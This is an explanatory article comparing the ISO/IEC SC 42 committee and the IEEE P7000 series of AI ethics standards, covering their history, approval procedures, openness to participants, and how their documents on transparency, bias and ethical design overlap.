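# How ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 and the IEEE's AI ethics standards relate

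## What are SC 42 and the IEEE's AI ethics standards?

SC 42 is the committee that writes international standards on artificial intelligence for the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The IEEE, a worldwide association of engineers, publishes its own standards on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems, the P7000 series. The IEEE began this work in 2016, and ISO and IEC created SC 42 a year later. Both groups have since covered transparency, bias and ethics, so a company looking for a standard on biased algorithms, for example, has two sets of documents to consult.

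SC 42 is a committee with members, a chair and a work programme, while the P7000 series is a set of numbered documents that several IEEE committees write.

### What a technical standard is

A technical standard is a written agreement on how to make, test, describe or manage something. Paper sizes and Wi-Fi are familiar examples. Following a standard is voluntary by default. A company can use only the parts it likes, and ISO, IEC and the IEEE cannot fine anyone for ignoring a standard. A standard gains legal force only from outside these bodies, for instance when a legislature refers to it in a law or a buyer writes it into a contract.

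ISO and IEC documents use "shall" for requirements, which an organisation has to meet before it can claim to conform, and "should" for recommendations, which are optional. ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard on how an organisation manages its AI work, contains requirements, so a company can hire an auditor to certify that it meets them.

ISO and IEC also publish documents of lower standing than a full International Standard. A technical specification (TS) can contain requirements, but a committee chooses one when the technology is still developing or when its members do not yet agree enough to issue a full standard. The committee must review the specification within three years and decide whether to keep it, make it a full standard or withdraw it. ISO/IEC TS 12791, SC 42's document on treating unwanted bias in machine learning, is a technical specification.

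A technical report (TR) only provides information, such as a survey of a field, an explanation of concepts or a collection of examples. It contains no requirements, so nobody can conform to it or be certified against it. SC 42's overview of ethical and societal concerns, ISO/IEC TR 24368, is a technical report.

The IEEE classifies its documents differently. An IEEE "standard" contains mandatory requirements, a "recommended practice" describes the IEEE's preferred procedures, and a "guide" lists alternatives without recommending one. Most of the finished P7000 documents are standards in this sense.

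### SC 42

ISO's members are national standards organisations, one for each country. The IEC is organised the same way and covers electrical and electronic technology. Computing belonged partly to each, so in 1987 they set up a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1. It divides its field among numbered subcommittees, including SC 7 for software and systems engineering, SC 37 for biometrics, and SC 42 for AI.

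JTC 1 resolved to create SC 42 at a meeting in Vladivostok in 2017, which ISO gives as the year of creation. The resolution still needed approval from the boards that oversee technical work at ISO and the IEC, which took until May 2018. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024), ISO's board had comments, and SC 42 answered them at its first meeting, in Beijing on 18–20 April 2018, with a resolution that added societal concerns to its programme of work. ISO's board accepted the resolution. The IEC replied that it had nothing further to do, because its own approval had included societal concerns from the start. At the Beijing meeting, SC 42 also agreed to take over the work on big data from an older JTC 1 group.

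SC 42 runs JTC 1's own programme of AI standards and advises other ISO and IEC committees that deal with AI in their fields. These fields vary widely, and ISO's list of committees that exchange documents with SC 42 includes those for railways, dentistry and cinematography. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) describes the programme as covering foundational standards, data, trustworthiness, applications, governance, computing methods, testing and, last, ethical and societal concerns.

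The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which represents the United States in ISO, holds SC 42's secretariat. It handles the committee's administration but does not decide what the standards contain. Wael William Diab, an American, has chaired SC 42 since its founding, and his term runs to the end of 2027.

SC 42's most recent membership count, in its business plan of September 2024, is inconsistent. One passage gives 40 P-members (national bodies that take an active part and are expected to vote) and 25 observers, while another gives 45 and 25, so between 65 and 70 countries had joined. The plan also lists more than 800 experts, about 250 people at each plenary meeting, 32 published documents and 44 active projects. By mid-2026 ISO credited SC 42 with 59 standards that support the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. This figure doesn't count everything the committee has published,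 but it suggests that output has grown quickly.

Five working groups do most of SC 42's drafting. They cover foundational standards, data, trustworthiness, applications and computing methods. SC 42 also has joint working groups with other committees on shared subjects, such as software testing with SC 7 and AI in health care with ISO's health informatics committee.

### The IEEE and *Ethically Aligned Design*

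The IEEE, originally the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a professional association. It runs conferences and journals, and through the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA) it develops and publishes technical standards, the best known of which are Ethernet and Wi-Fi. Ethics was a departure for an organisation known for standards that let devices communicate.

In April 2016 IEEE SA launched what is now the IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems. According to IEEE SA's *Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (AIS)*, the initiative's mission is to see that everyone involved in developing such systems is "educated and trained to prioritize ethical considerations". Its volunteers came from engineering, law, philosophy and public policy, and worked in committees on separate topics.

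Their main product was *Ethically Aligned Design*, a book-length collection of ethical issues and recommendations. The initiative released version 1 for public comment in December 2016 and version 2 in December 2017. The "First Edition" of March 2019 is, despite its name, the third text. It rests on eight general principles:

- human rights
- well-being
- data agency, meaning people's control over their own data
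- effectiveness
- transparency
- accountability
- awareness of misuse
- competence

The book's principles are not standards. An engineer who reads that a system ought to be transparent still does not know how transparent it should be, to whom, or how anyone would check. The P7000 projects were meant to fill that gap. *IEEE P7003 Standard for Algorithmic Bias Considerations* (Koene, Dowthwaite and Seth, 2018) describes the aim as turning the principles into "actionable guidelines or frameworks" that industry could use as standards.

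A principle becomes a project through IEEE SA's ordinary procedure. A group of interested people writes a project authorisation request (PAR), explaining what the proposed standard would cover and why it is needed. An IEEE SA committee reviews the request and makes a recommendation to the IEEE SA Standards Board. If the board approves, the project gets a number starting with P, and a working group begins writing the standard. The P is dropped on publication, so P7001 became IEEE 7001.

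*Ethically Aligned Design* and the earliest standards project, P7000, developed at the same time within one initiative. The Standards Board had already approved P7000, on ethical concerns in system design, by 5 October 2016, the date of a notice in the mail archive of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's protocols (IETF's *IEEE-SA NesCom and RevCom recommendations from September 2016*, 2016). Version 1 of the book came out two months later. Later projects could draw on the book while its text was still changing. It was still "a living document" when IP-Watch (2017) reported on a new batch of projects in November 2017.

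Koene and colleagues counted 11 projects by 2018. Ziegler surveyed the field in 2019 and found 14 IEEE working groups, none of which had finished its standard (*A Landscape Analysis of Standardisation in the Field of Artificial Intelligence*, 2020). One group, working on P7005, wanted a "GDPR for Employees", named after the EU's data protection law. P7006 was to describe a personal AI agent that would act for its owner when other machines requested the owner's data.

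### The P7000 series in late 2026

The series has since grown well beyond those first projects. The statuses below come from IEEE SA's *IEEE portfolio of AIS technology and impact standards and standards projects* and *PARs Under Development*, and from the Standards Board's approvals up to September 2026. The years listed are those in the documents' numbers and show when the board approved each text, which is sometimes months before publication.

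| Number | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 7000 | Ethical concerns in system design | Published (2021) |
| 7001 | Transparency of autonomous systems | Published (2021) |
| 7002 | Data privacy process | Published (2022) |
| 7003 | Algorithmic bias | Published (2024) |
| P7004 | Child and student data | In progress |
| P7004.1 | Virtual classrooms | In progress as of April 2024 |
| 7005 | Employers' handling of staff data | Published (2021) |
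| P7006 | Personal AI agents | No longer listed |
| 7007 | Formal vocabulary for ethical robotics | Published (2021) |
| P7007.1 | Formal vocabulary for AI risks in robotics | In progress |
| P7008 | Nudging by robots and AI systems | In progress |
| 7009 | Fail-safe design | Published (2024) |
| P7009.1 | Intervening when systems behave abnormally | In progress |
| 7010 | Effects on human well-being | Published (2020), recommended practice |
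| P7010.1 | Well-being and corporate responsibility | In progress |
| P7011 | Trustworthiness of news sources | In progress |
| 7012 | Machine-readable privacy terms | Published (2025) |
| P7013 | Automated facial analysis | No longer listed; group dissolved in 2019 |
| 7014 | Emulated empathy | Published (2024) |
| 7014.1 | Emulated empathy in general-purpose AI "partners" | Published (2026), recommended practice |
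| 7015 | Data and AI literacy | Approved (2026) |
| P7016, P7016.1 | Metaverse systems; educational metadata | In progress |
| P7017 | Human-robot interaction | In progress |
| P7018 | Security of generative AI models | In progress |
| P7019 | AI and Earth law principles | In progress |
| P7020 | Transparency and accuracy in media | In progress |
| P7021 | AI in long-term climate projections | In progress |
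| P7022 | Generative and agentic AI in companies | In progress |
| P7023 | Readiness for human-AI identity integration | In progress |
| P7024 | Forensic technologies | In progress |
| P7025 | Digital humanism | In progress |
| P7027 | Human-robot relationships at home and school | In progress |
| P7030 | Ethics of extended reality | In progress |

Eight of the eleven original projects, P7000 to P7010, have produced a finished document. P7008 has not, though it was approved more than nine years ago, in June 2017, according to IEEE SA's *Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems*. A nudge here is an open or hidden suggestion or manipulation with which a system tries to influence what a person does or feels. Work on children's data is also unfinished. IEEE SA's *Standard for Child and Student Data Governance* still lists P7004 as an active project,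 and IEEE SA had a companion project for virtual classrooms open in April 2024.

In December 2019 the IEEE committee responsible for P7013 voted, with no objections, to dissolve its working group. The minutes, IEEE (2019), also record an agreement that work on automated facial analysis should continue, and an action to look into what SC 37, JTC 1's biometrics subcommittee, was doing in the area. Neither P7013 nor P7006 is on IEEE SA's current lists, and there is no sign that anyone is working on either, though this does not quite prove that the Standards Board formally withdrew them.

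P7020, "Standard for Transparency, Accuracy, and Source Integrity in Media and Public-facing Information", is among the newer projects. IEEE SA (2025) listed it among the Standards Board's approvals of 4 November 2025. This approval allows drafting to begin, so newspapers and broadcasters have no finished standard to follow yet. The same list includes 7012, on machine-readable privacy terms, as a completed standard.

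IEEE SA approved 7014.1 in February 2026 (IEEE SA, 2026) and opened P7022, on generative and agentic AI, in March (IEEE SA, 2026). P7007.1 is on an IEEE SA list covering May and early June (IEEE SA, 2026). Between June and September, IEEE SA added P7024, P7025 and P7027 and approved 7015 (IEEE SA, 2026).

Several IEEE groups share responsibility for the series. The Robotics and Automation Society is responsible for P7008, the Computer Society's learning-technology committee for P7004, and its AI committee for 7015. Many of the newer projects belong to the committee on the social implications of technology. The standards are linked more by their shared number range and origin than by a common plan of work.

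### Different starting points

SC 42 began with a broad technical programme, and ethics became one part of it. According to its business plan, the committee gathers non-technical requirements, including business needs, regulation, policy and ethics, and translates them into technical ones. A concern about fairness may therefore be addressed in a document on data quality or risk management, where readers might not think to look for it.

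The IEEE started from ethical questions when it chose which standards to write for the P7000 series. This is probably why the series has whole documents on subjects that a technical programme might never have chosen, such as machines that imitate empathy or employers that collect data on their staff.

The contrast between the two is easy to exaggerate. SC 42 took up societal concerns at its first meeting, before ISO had finished approving the committee, and in the IEC's view they were part of its work from the start. The IEEE's work on AI as a whole did not begin with ethics. IEEE SA's portfolio includes a 2010 standard on AI for diagnosing equipment faults, published six years before the Global Initiative began, and most of its AI documents today cover topics such as face recognition, knowledge graphs and number formats for machine learning.

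## Who decides, who can take part and who can read the result?

Countries vote to approve SC 42 standards, while individual people or organisations vote to approve IEEE ones. Both need a majority of about three-quarters. The two processes differ more in who gets a vote and how much of the work outsiders can see.

### How SC 42 turns a proposal into a draft

SC 42 works under the ISO/IEC Directives, the procedural rulebook for ISO and IEC committees. The 2026 edition (ISO/IEC, 2026) is the first to apply a single set of procedures across both organisations, and it replaces a former JTC 1 supplement. SC 42 produced its earlier standards under the previous rules.

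Suppose engineers in one country want an international standard on testing the chatbots that banks use. Their national body has to propose it to SC 42, because the engineers can't do so themselves. It must include a first draft or at least an outline, and nominate a project leader. Other committees, Category A liaisons, SC 42's secretariat and the boards above SC 42 can also make proposals.

The P-members then vote. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and in a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of the approving countries must also promise experts. This keeps the committee from taking on a project that nobody will write. A no vote counts only if the country justifies it.

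| Stage | Text | Who acts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | P-members vote | 12 weeks, sometimes 8 |
| Preparatory | Working draft | Experts write | Until they reach consensus |
| Committee | Committee draft | P-members and observers comment | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Enquiry | Enquiry draft (DIS) | All national bodies vote | 12 weeks |
| Approval | FDIS | All national bodies vote | 6 weeks |
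| Publication | International Standard | ISO and IEC publish | Within 6 weeks |

National bodies appoint most of the experts who write the working draft, but the experts act in a personal capacity. A German expert, for example, doesn't have to defend a German position. Countries state their positions at the committee stage, when they send comments on the text.

At the committee stage, the chair normally judges without a vote whether the P-members have reached consensus, which the Directives define as general agreement without "sustained opposition" to substantial issues by an important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leaders decide whether an objection counts as sustained opposition. If it does, they have to try to resolve it, but they can go ahead if they fail. The chair therefore has considerable influence despite having no vote. A dissatisfied party can appeal, and if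 there is doubt about consensus, a two-thirds vote of the P-members can settle the matter.

ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, though a committee can get one extension of up to a year.

### Counting 40 votes

An FDIS passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. The second condition includes votes from outside the P-membership because every national body in ISO and the IEC may vote on an FDIS, including those of countries that never joined SC 42.

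If 40 countries vote yes or no and all are P-members, the first condition requires 27 yes votes, since two-thirds of 40 is 26.7. That would leave 13 votes against, but the second condition allows only 10. The standard therefore needs 30 yes votes, or 75%, and the two-thirds condition makes no difference here.

The P-member threshold starts to matter when other countries also vote. Suppose only 24 of the 40 are P-members, and they split 14 to 10 in favour while the other 16 countries all vote yes. The total is again 30 to 10, but the standard fails because only 58% of the P-members support it. The threshold thus prevents countries that didn't work on a text from outvoting those that did.

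Abstentions do not count, and neither do votes against that come without technical comments. For example, if 28 members vote for a standard and 12 vote against, 30% are against and the standard fails. But if three of the 12 give no technical comments, only 9 of the remaining 37 votes are against, or 24%, and the standard passes.

The enquiry draft must meet the same two conditions. If it passes and needs no technical changes, the committee can skip the FDIS and publish. If there is an FDIS, nobody can make technical changes to it, so a country that finds a fault can vote no or leave a comment for the next revision.

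Technical specifications, such as SC 42's text on treating bias, have a shorter approval process. They need a two-thirds majority of the P-members voting in an eight-week ballot, and countries outside the committee have no vote.

### How the IEEE approves a standard

An IEEE project starts when the Standards Board approves a project authorisation request. No country has to sponsor it. The authorisation lasts four years, but IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* allows the board to extend it by one or more years and sets no limit on the number of extensions. This helps explain how P7008, the nudging project, can still be open.

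A working group then writes the draft, using either the individual or the entity method. In the individual method, people take part based on their own qualifications and experience. In the entity method, the members are organisations such as companies, universities and government agencies. Each sends a representative, who may vote as the organisation instructs.

The working group doesn't approve its own draft. That is the job of a separate balloting group, which IEEE SA forms by inviting everyone who has registered an interest. Each voter declares an interest category, such as producer or user, and no category may make up more than a third of the group. The vote then has to meet these conditions:

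- At least 75% of the group must return a ballot.
- Abstentions must stay below 30% of the ballots returned.
- At least 75% of those who vote yes, or no with comments, must approve.

In a balloting group of 40, at least 30 people must return a ballot. If exactly 30 do and 8 of them abstain, 22 votes remain, and 17 yes votes are enough. So fewer than half of the group can approve a standard. The FDIS rule has no minimum turnout, but a P-member that fails to vote risks being downgraded to observer.

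IEEE SA ignores a no vote without comments when it calculates approval, much as ISO and the IEC do. If the drafters can't satisfy an objector, they have to send the objection, the objector's name and their own reply to the whole balloting group, whose members may then change their votes.

The Standards Board votes last, and IEEE SA's *Standards Board Bylaws* require approval by 75% of the voting members present. The board checks that the ballot followed the rules and that the drafters considered the objections. It leaves technical decisions to the committees below it and doesn't hear appeals about those decisions. IEEE SA's Board of Governors appoints the Standards Board, and IEEE SA's members elect some of the governors.

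### Joining

People can join SC 42 only by appointment from the national body of a P-member or from an organisation in liaison with the committee. The leader of a working group can invite a guest with useful knowledge to at most two meetings. After that, the guest also needs an appointment. Each national body organises participation in its own country, so access depends partly on where a person lives.

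The liaison route suits large organisations best. A Category A liaison must be a non-profit legal entity with members worldwide or across a broad region, and two-thirds of the P-members that vote must accept it. These rules exclude a local campaign group but could admit an international consumer federation. ISO/IEC JTC 1 lists more than 80 liaisons for SC 42. Nineteen are Category A and two are Category C, the category for organisations that contribute to a single working group. Many of the others are with ISO and IEC committees.

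Any interested person can attend an IEEE standards meeting. In the individual method, only officers have to be paying members, so others can join a working group and help write the standard without paying dues, though some groups charge meeting fees.

Voting in the final ballot costs money. IEEE SA's *IEEE Standards Association Operations Manual* (2026) lists annual dues of $68 for IEEE members and $306 for others. A non-member can instead pay a fee for a single ballot. Under the entity method, universities, non-profits, government agencies and companies with revenue below $5 million pay $4,200 a year, and the largest companies pay $16,000. Each organisation gets one vote, whatever its size.

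The membership list in IEEE Computer Society's *Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee* gives some idea of who turns up. This is the committee responsible for IEEE 7015, on data and AI literacy, though not for most of the P7000 series. The undated list has 82 names:

- About 26 people give a university or a university research centre as their affiliation.
- Twelve come from Chinese companies, including three from Alibaba and two each from Huawei and Lenovo.
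- Fourteen put "Self".
- The rest include people from NVIDIA, Lockheed Martin, the City of Toronto and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law.

The group is mixed, but it is hardly a cross-section of the people AI affects. The law centre is one of very few civil-society organisations on the list.

### Seeing drafts and reading the finished text

SC 42's early drafts circulate among national bodies, their experts and liaison organisations. The public's main chance to comment comes at the enquiry stage, when ISO says its members make the draft available to "the widest possible range of national stakeholders" and base their vote on the comments they receive. An individual's comment therefore reaches SC 42 only if the national body takes it up.

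The IEEE holds a 60-day public review when the first ballot opens. Anyone in the world can buy the draft and send comments to the people working on it, who must consider and answer each one. A commenter whose suggestion leads to a change can ask for the revised draft. Before the ballot, outsiders can follow the work by attending meetings. The entity method is more closed, since organisations that haven't paid for membership can observe its meetings but cannot get the drafts.

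Open meetings also have limits. IEEE SA does not encourage journalists to attend, and any who do must tell the chair. Only an officer of the group may record a meeting, and the officer must delete the recording once the minutes are ready.

A standard can be drafted openly and still cost money to read. Both organisations sell standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI in an organisation. ISO and the IEC hold the copyright in theirs, although national bodies may republish them as national standards.

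Both sides make exceptions. In January 2023 the IEEE made a collection of AI ethics standards, including IEEE 7000, available through its GET Program, which gives the public free access to selected standards. ISO and the IEC also offer some JTC 1 standards as free downloads. Readers can't tell from the publisher's name whether a standard is free, so they have to check each title.

### Is the IEEE more open?

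An individual with time to spare can take part more easily in the IEEE's work than in SC 42's. A software tester who cares about biased hiring tools can join an IEEE working group that uses the individual method, propose wording and argue for it, and then vote on the result for a few hundred dollars at most. In SC 42, the tester would first have to persuade a national body or a liaison organisation to appoint them, and would still have no vote of their own.

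Time may be a bigger obstacle than money, though. Drafting a standard takes years of meetings, and a company can pay its staff to attend them while most volunteers have to use their evenings. Under the IEEE's individual method, ten employees of the same firm can also join a balloting group and cast ten votes, unless the Standards Board finds that the firm dominates the process.

IEEE SA has safeguards against this. Participants have to disclose their employer and anyone else who supports their participation. If the Standards Board finds dominance, it usually merges the votes of everyone affiliated with the dominant party into one. But somebody has to notice the dominance first, and a company can influence a draft just by supplying the people who do most of the writing.

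Under a rule about personal data, an organisation that is an entity member can ask IEEE SA for the names and email addresses of participants who claim to work for it. An employee who hoped to speak as a private engineer, perhaps against the employer's interests, might therefore hesitate.

The IEEE also has no equivalent of a national vote. Its one-third limit applies to interests such as producers and users, so a balloting group could meet every condition with nobody from Africa or South America in it. In SC 42, a country that sends one expert has the same vote as a country that sends 50, and a country that sends none can still vote on the enquiry draft and the FDIS. A government that wants to use a standard in its own law may care more about having an equal national vote than about whether anyone can attend a drafting meeting.

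Countries with equal votes can still have unequal influence. The Directives let a P-member become an observer if it consistently lacks the expertise to vote or join working groups, and they encourage countries without enough expert input to abstain. This suggests that some countries struggle to keep up with the work. By the time such a country votes, experts from better-resourced ones may have settled most of the wording.

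A national vote can also hide disagreement within a country. National bodies are supposed to take account of all relevant interests in their country, but the ballot shows only "yes", "no" or "abstain". It doesn't show whether consumer groups took part in the decision or whether a few large companies made it.

On balance, the IEEE is more open to individuals and its drafting is easier to watch, while SC 42 gives countries a more equal formal say. Neither does much for people who are affected by AI but have no employer, association or national body to support them.

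### Rivals in the same room

Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, found that ISO's efforts focused mainly on market efficiency and the IEEE's on ethical concerns. He worried that neither would do enough to spread a culture of safety in AI research, partly because leading research organisations that shared this concern were "conspicuously absent" from standards work. He advised AI laboratories to learn how standardisation works, and groups such as the Partnership on AI to consider becoming liaisons.

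That was seven years ago, when SC 42 was a year old and most of the P7000 series was unfinished, so it doesn't reliably show who takes part now. Still, nobody on the IEEE committee's list gives OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or Microsoft as an affiliation. Some of these companies' employees may work in other groups, including SC 42's.

Political rivalry seems to hinder cooperation less than one might expect. Von Ingersleben-Seip (2023), in *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting*, points out that technical experts from the United States and China readily work together on technical AI standards in transnational standard-setting organisations. Governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical AI standards in international organisations.

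She explains the difference with three variables: the actors who make up an organisation's membership, such as engineers or governments, the issues they work on, and the "games" they play when they try to set standards in a particular type of organisation. Her empirical analysis, which she calls preliminary, supports the idea that all three affect the chances of cooperation.

Her initial contrast is between experts dealing with technical issues and governments dealing with ethical ones. Because both the participants and the subject change, it cannot show how much each matters. The P7000 series is a useful comparison because it gives ethical issues to experts. If they cooperate as readily on bias or transparency as on data formats, who takes part probably matters more than the subject. Huawei and Lockheed Martin are both listed as members of an IEEE committee responsible for a P7000 standard,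 which is slight evidence of cooperation, although the list doesn't show how well they work together.

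## Where do their documents cover the same ground, and how do they differ?

A developer can use most of the IEEE's and SC 42's documents on transparency, bias and ethics together, because they serve different purposes. For example, an IEEE document might set out the steps for designing one product, while its SC 42 counterpart defines terms or catalogues methods. The documents duplicate each other most clearly on bias. Some terms differ, but the requirements don't seem to contradict each other.

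| Subject | IEEE | SC 42 | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 7001 | ISO/IEC 12792 | Complementary |
| Logging | Part of 7001 | ISO/IEC 24970 | Probably overlapping |
| Bias | 7003 | TR 24027, TS 12791 | Partly duplicate |
| Ethics in design | 7000 | TR 24368, drafts TS 22443 and TS 25571 | Mostly complementary |
| Nudging | P7008 | ISO/IEC 25029 | Too early to tell |
| Certification | CertifAIEd | ISO/IEC 42001 | Complementary |

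### Transparency

IEEE 7001 defines levels of transparency for different groups of people, so that an assessor can test which level a system reaches for each group. If a bank uses an AI system to score loan applications, for example, the loan officer needs to understand a score well enough to question it, while someone investigating a series of bad decisions needs a record of what the system did.

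Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023), in *AI Watch*, reviewed a draft of the standard from October 2021, shortly before the IEEE approved it. In that draft, the first two levels for users call for documentation and interactive training material. Expert users must also be able to rehearse working with the system. At the higher levels, the system has to explain its decisions.

The reviewers found some of the wording too vague to test against. Two assessors could easily disagree about whether an explanation is "detailed" or "appropriate". The draft also did not specify how to produce the explanations, and the reviewers doubted that existing methods could reliably reach the highest levels.

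SC 42 catalogues such methods in ISO/IEC TS 6254. According to the draft that Soler Garrido and colleagues read, researchers have not yet settled whether the explanations from several of these methods reflect how the system reached its decision. A system might therefore give the loan officer a clear explanation that is wrong.

ISO/IEC 12792, published in November 2025, has no comparable scale. It is a taxonomy, or classification, of the information that people might need about an AI system, in four parts:

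- **Context:** effects on society, workers, consumers and the environment
- **System:** intended uses, uses to avoid, and limitations
- **Model:** the algorithm and how the developer built the model
- **Dataset:** where the data came from and its known biases

If the bank builds its system on another company's general-purpose model, it can refer to that company's documentation for the model and write its own for the system as a whole.

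The taxonomy does not require the bank to publish everything on the list. CEN-CENELEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), the European edition with the same text, gives examples of information that an organisation may have reason to withhold, such as proprietary source code or the pay of the workers who labelled the data. An organisation can also weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each disclosure. It could probably use the taxonomy conscientiously and still disclose rather little.

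The bank could use the two standards together, ISO/IEC 12792 to decide what to document and IEEE 7001 to check whether that documentation gives loan officers and investigators enough information.

Duplication is more likely in logging. The IEEE draft covered recording inputs, outputs, decisions and internal events, and Soler Garrido and colleagues knew of no other standard that gave such guidance specifically for AI. SC 42 has since drafted ISO/IEC 24970 on AI system logging. In June 2026 ISO listed it as a final draft (FDIS), ready for the last vote.

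### Bias and the hiring example

SC 42 and the IEEE both treat some bias as acceptable. A hiring system, for example, has to favour some applicants over others, ideally the better qualified ones. SC 42 therefore writes about "unwanted" bias, and the IEEE about "unjustified" or "harmful" bias.

TR 24027 groups the sources of unwanted bias by whether they arise in people's thinking, in data or in engineering decisions. It then describes ways to measure and treat bias. TS 12791 builds on it and adds requirements, from identifying the people a system could affect to monitoring the system in use. It covers only machine learning that sorts things into categories or predicts a number.

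IEEE 7003 describes a process for finding, assessing and documenting bias. The IEEE working group says the standard centres on a "bias profile" and allows for using bias intentionally as well as reducing harmful bias. The January 2022 draft classified bias by mechanism, such as omission or skew, and also covered organisational matters such as the development team's skills.

A hypothetical hiring system can illustrate how the documents differ in practice. It screens 100 applicants from each of two groups and selects 60 from group A and 30 from group B. The selection ratio is 30% divided by 60%, or 0.5, so applicants from group B are half as likely to be selected.

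**With TR 24027**, the developer can choose among several measures of fairness. The contents list in ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) includes demographic parity and equality of opportunity, which can give opposite answers here. Demographic parity compares selection rates, so the system fails, with 60% against 30%. Equality of opportunity compares only the applicants who are qualified. Suppose everyone the system selects is qualified:

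| Qualified applicants | Group A selected | Group B selected | Equality of opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 in A, 40 in B | 60 of 80 (75%) | 30 of 40 (75%) | Met |
| 60 in A, 60 in B | 60 of 60 (100%) | 30 of 60 (50%) | Not met |

The selection ratio is 0.5 in both cases. The answer also depends on who decides which applicants are qualified. If the developer relies on managers' past hiring decisions, the figures may reproduce the managers' prejudices.

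**TS 12791** requires the developer to set acceptance criteria before evaluating the system and justify them in writing. For instance, the company might allow the system to reject at most 25% of the qualified applicants in either group. The system would then just pass in the first case in the table but fail in the second, because it rejects half of group B's qualified applicants.

The company would then also have to tell the relevant stakeholders about the difference between the groups and explain it. But in ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), this duty concerns differences in how correct the results are, so a selection ratio of 0.5 does not trigger it by itself. If there is an identified risk of unwanted bias, the developer must consider how outcomes differ between groups when choosing the model's input features.

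A developer using **IEEE 7003** would look for the cause of the gap and decide whether it is justified. For example, the system might use postcodes, which can act as a proxy for ethnicity. The draft required the developer to define measures of bias, justify them given the system's purpose, and document the risks and what the team did about them.

None of the three appears to set a universal threshold. TS 12791 leaves the limits to the organisation, and TR 24027, as a technical report, sets no requirements. Soler Garrido and colleagues wanted more guidance on thresholds in the IEEE draft, and IEEE (2024) mentions no numerical limit in its summary of the finished standard. Developers therefore have to look elsewhere, starting with the law, to find out whether 0.5 is acceptable.

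IEEE 7003 and TS 12791 overlap a lot. Both have the developer identify affected people, check the data, look for proxies and keep monitoring the system. A company that has done this work for one could reuse much of it for the other. The IEEE's process applies to more kinds of system, while TS 12791 has a separate clause on techniques for treating bias in data and models.

### Doubts about standardising fairness

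Some experts doubt that standards bodies should deal with fairness at all. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 AI standards experts about fairness in large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Many doubted that bodies used to settling disagreements on technical grounds could handle a question of values. Others thought these bodies could offer technical guidance as long as they did not prescribe an ethical position.

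The law also varies between countries. Under the "four-fifths rule" in the United States, a selection ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination. In the hiring example, group B would need 48 successful applicants to reach 0.8. One interviewee said that British equality laws would make it illegal to deploy a standard that follows this rule. That is one person's reading of the law, but it shows why an international committee might avoid choosing a number.

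Roberts and Ziosi also point out that TR 24027 treats bias as a special case of an accuracy problem, and argue that it doesn't deal directly with fairness. This seems a little harsh, since the report gives an overview of fairness and several ways to measure it. Their broader point still holds, because a developer can calculate all these measures without knowing which matters morally.

Bias is also harder to measure when the hiring system uses a language model to summarize applications instead of accepting or rejecting them. There is no selection rate to compare, but the summaries might praise group A's leadership and group B's helpfulness. TS 12791 does not cover this kind of task. IEEE 7003 is less tied to particular techniques, but that does not mean its process works well for language models.

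Roberts and Ziosi chose their interviewees for variety, so their study is better evidence of which objections exist than of how common they are. They conclude that traditional standards bodies should write higher-level process standards for well-established problems and work with faster-moving organisations that can develop detailed tests. On this view, leaving the threshold open is a sensible way to limit the scope of an international standard.

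### Ethics in design

IEEE 7000 is a process for building ethical values into a product from the start. ISO and the IEC have republished it, and the text in ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Standard model process for addressing ethical concerns during system design* (2022) mentions a care robot for a nursing home as a possible use. For such a robot, the five processes might work like this:

1. **Concept of operations and context exploration.** The team describes what the robot will do and whom it will affect, including residents, nurses and visiting relatives.
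2. **Ethical values elicitation and prioritisation.** The team finds out what these people care about and ranks the values. Residents may put privacy first, while their relatives worry more about safety.
3. **Ethical requirements definition.** The team turns the values into requirements that engineers can build and check. One might be that the camera stays off in bathrooms unless a resident calls for help.
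4. **Ethical risk-based design.** The team considers how the design could fail to respect these values and adds safeguards, such as a physical cover for the lens.
5. **Transparency management.** The team tells stakeholders about the ethical concerns and how the design deals with them.

An auditor should be able to use the written record to trace the lens cover back to the residents' wish for privacy, but the record cannot prove that the team ranked the values correctly. IEEE 7000 does not prescribe what is ethical, and ISO/IEC/IEEE warn that using it cannot guarantee an ethical system.

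The process also needs a reasonably clear context. It works better for a language-teaching chatbot than for a computer chip with many possible uses. Soler Garrido and colleagues expected the same difficulty with general-purpose AI.

SC 42's overview of ethical and societal concerns, TR 24368, covers principles and methods. ISO/IEC JTC 1 describes it as "not intended to advocate for any specific set of values", a neutrality it shares with IEEE 7000. TR 24368 does not give teams a procedure to follow, however, so it is useful background for IEEE 7000 and not a replacement for it.

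SC 42's newer drafts may come closer to the IEEE's standards. TS 22443 will give guidance on addressing societal concerns and ethical considerations, and TS 25571 will provide an example template for documenting a system's ethical issues. In June 2026, TS 22443 had reached the approval stage, while TS 25571 was still a committee draft. The template could be a convenient place to record the results of applying IEEE 7000, although that standard already has an annex on making a "case for ethics". If TS 22443 sets out a design process, the overlap will be larger.

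Both bodies are also drafting standards on nudging. The IEEE's P7008 is still in progress, and SC 42's ISO/IEC 25029, on "AI-enhanced nudging", is out for its enquiry vote as of June 2026. It is too early to tell whether they duplicate each other, because neither text is final.

### Certifying a product or an organisation

The IEEE's CertifAIEd certification programme assesses a particular AI product, system or service, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 certification covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies and procedures it uses to manage its AI work.

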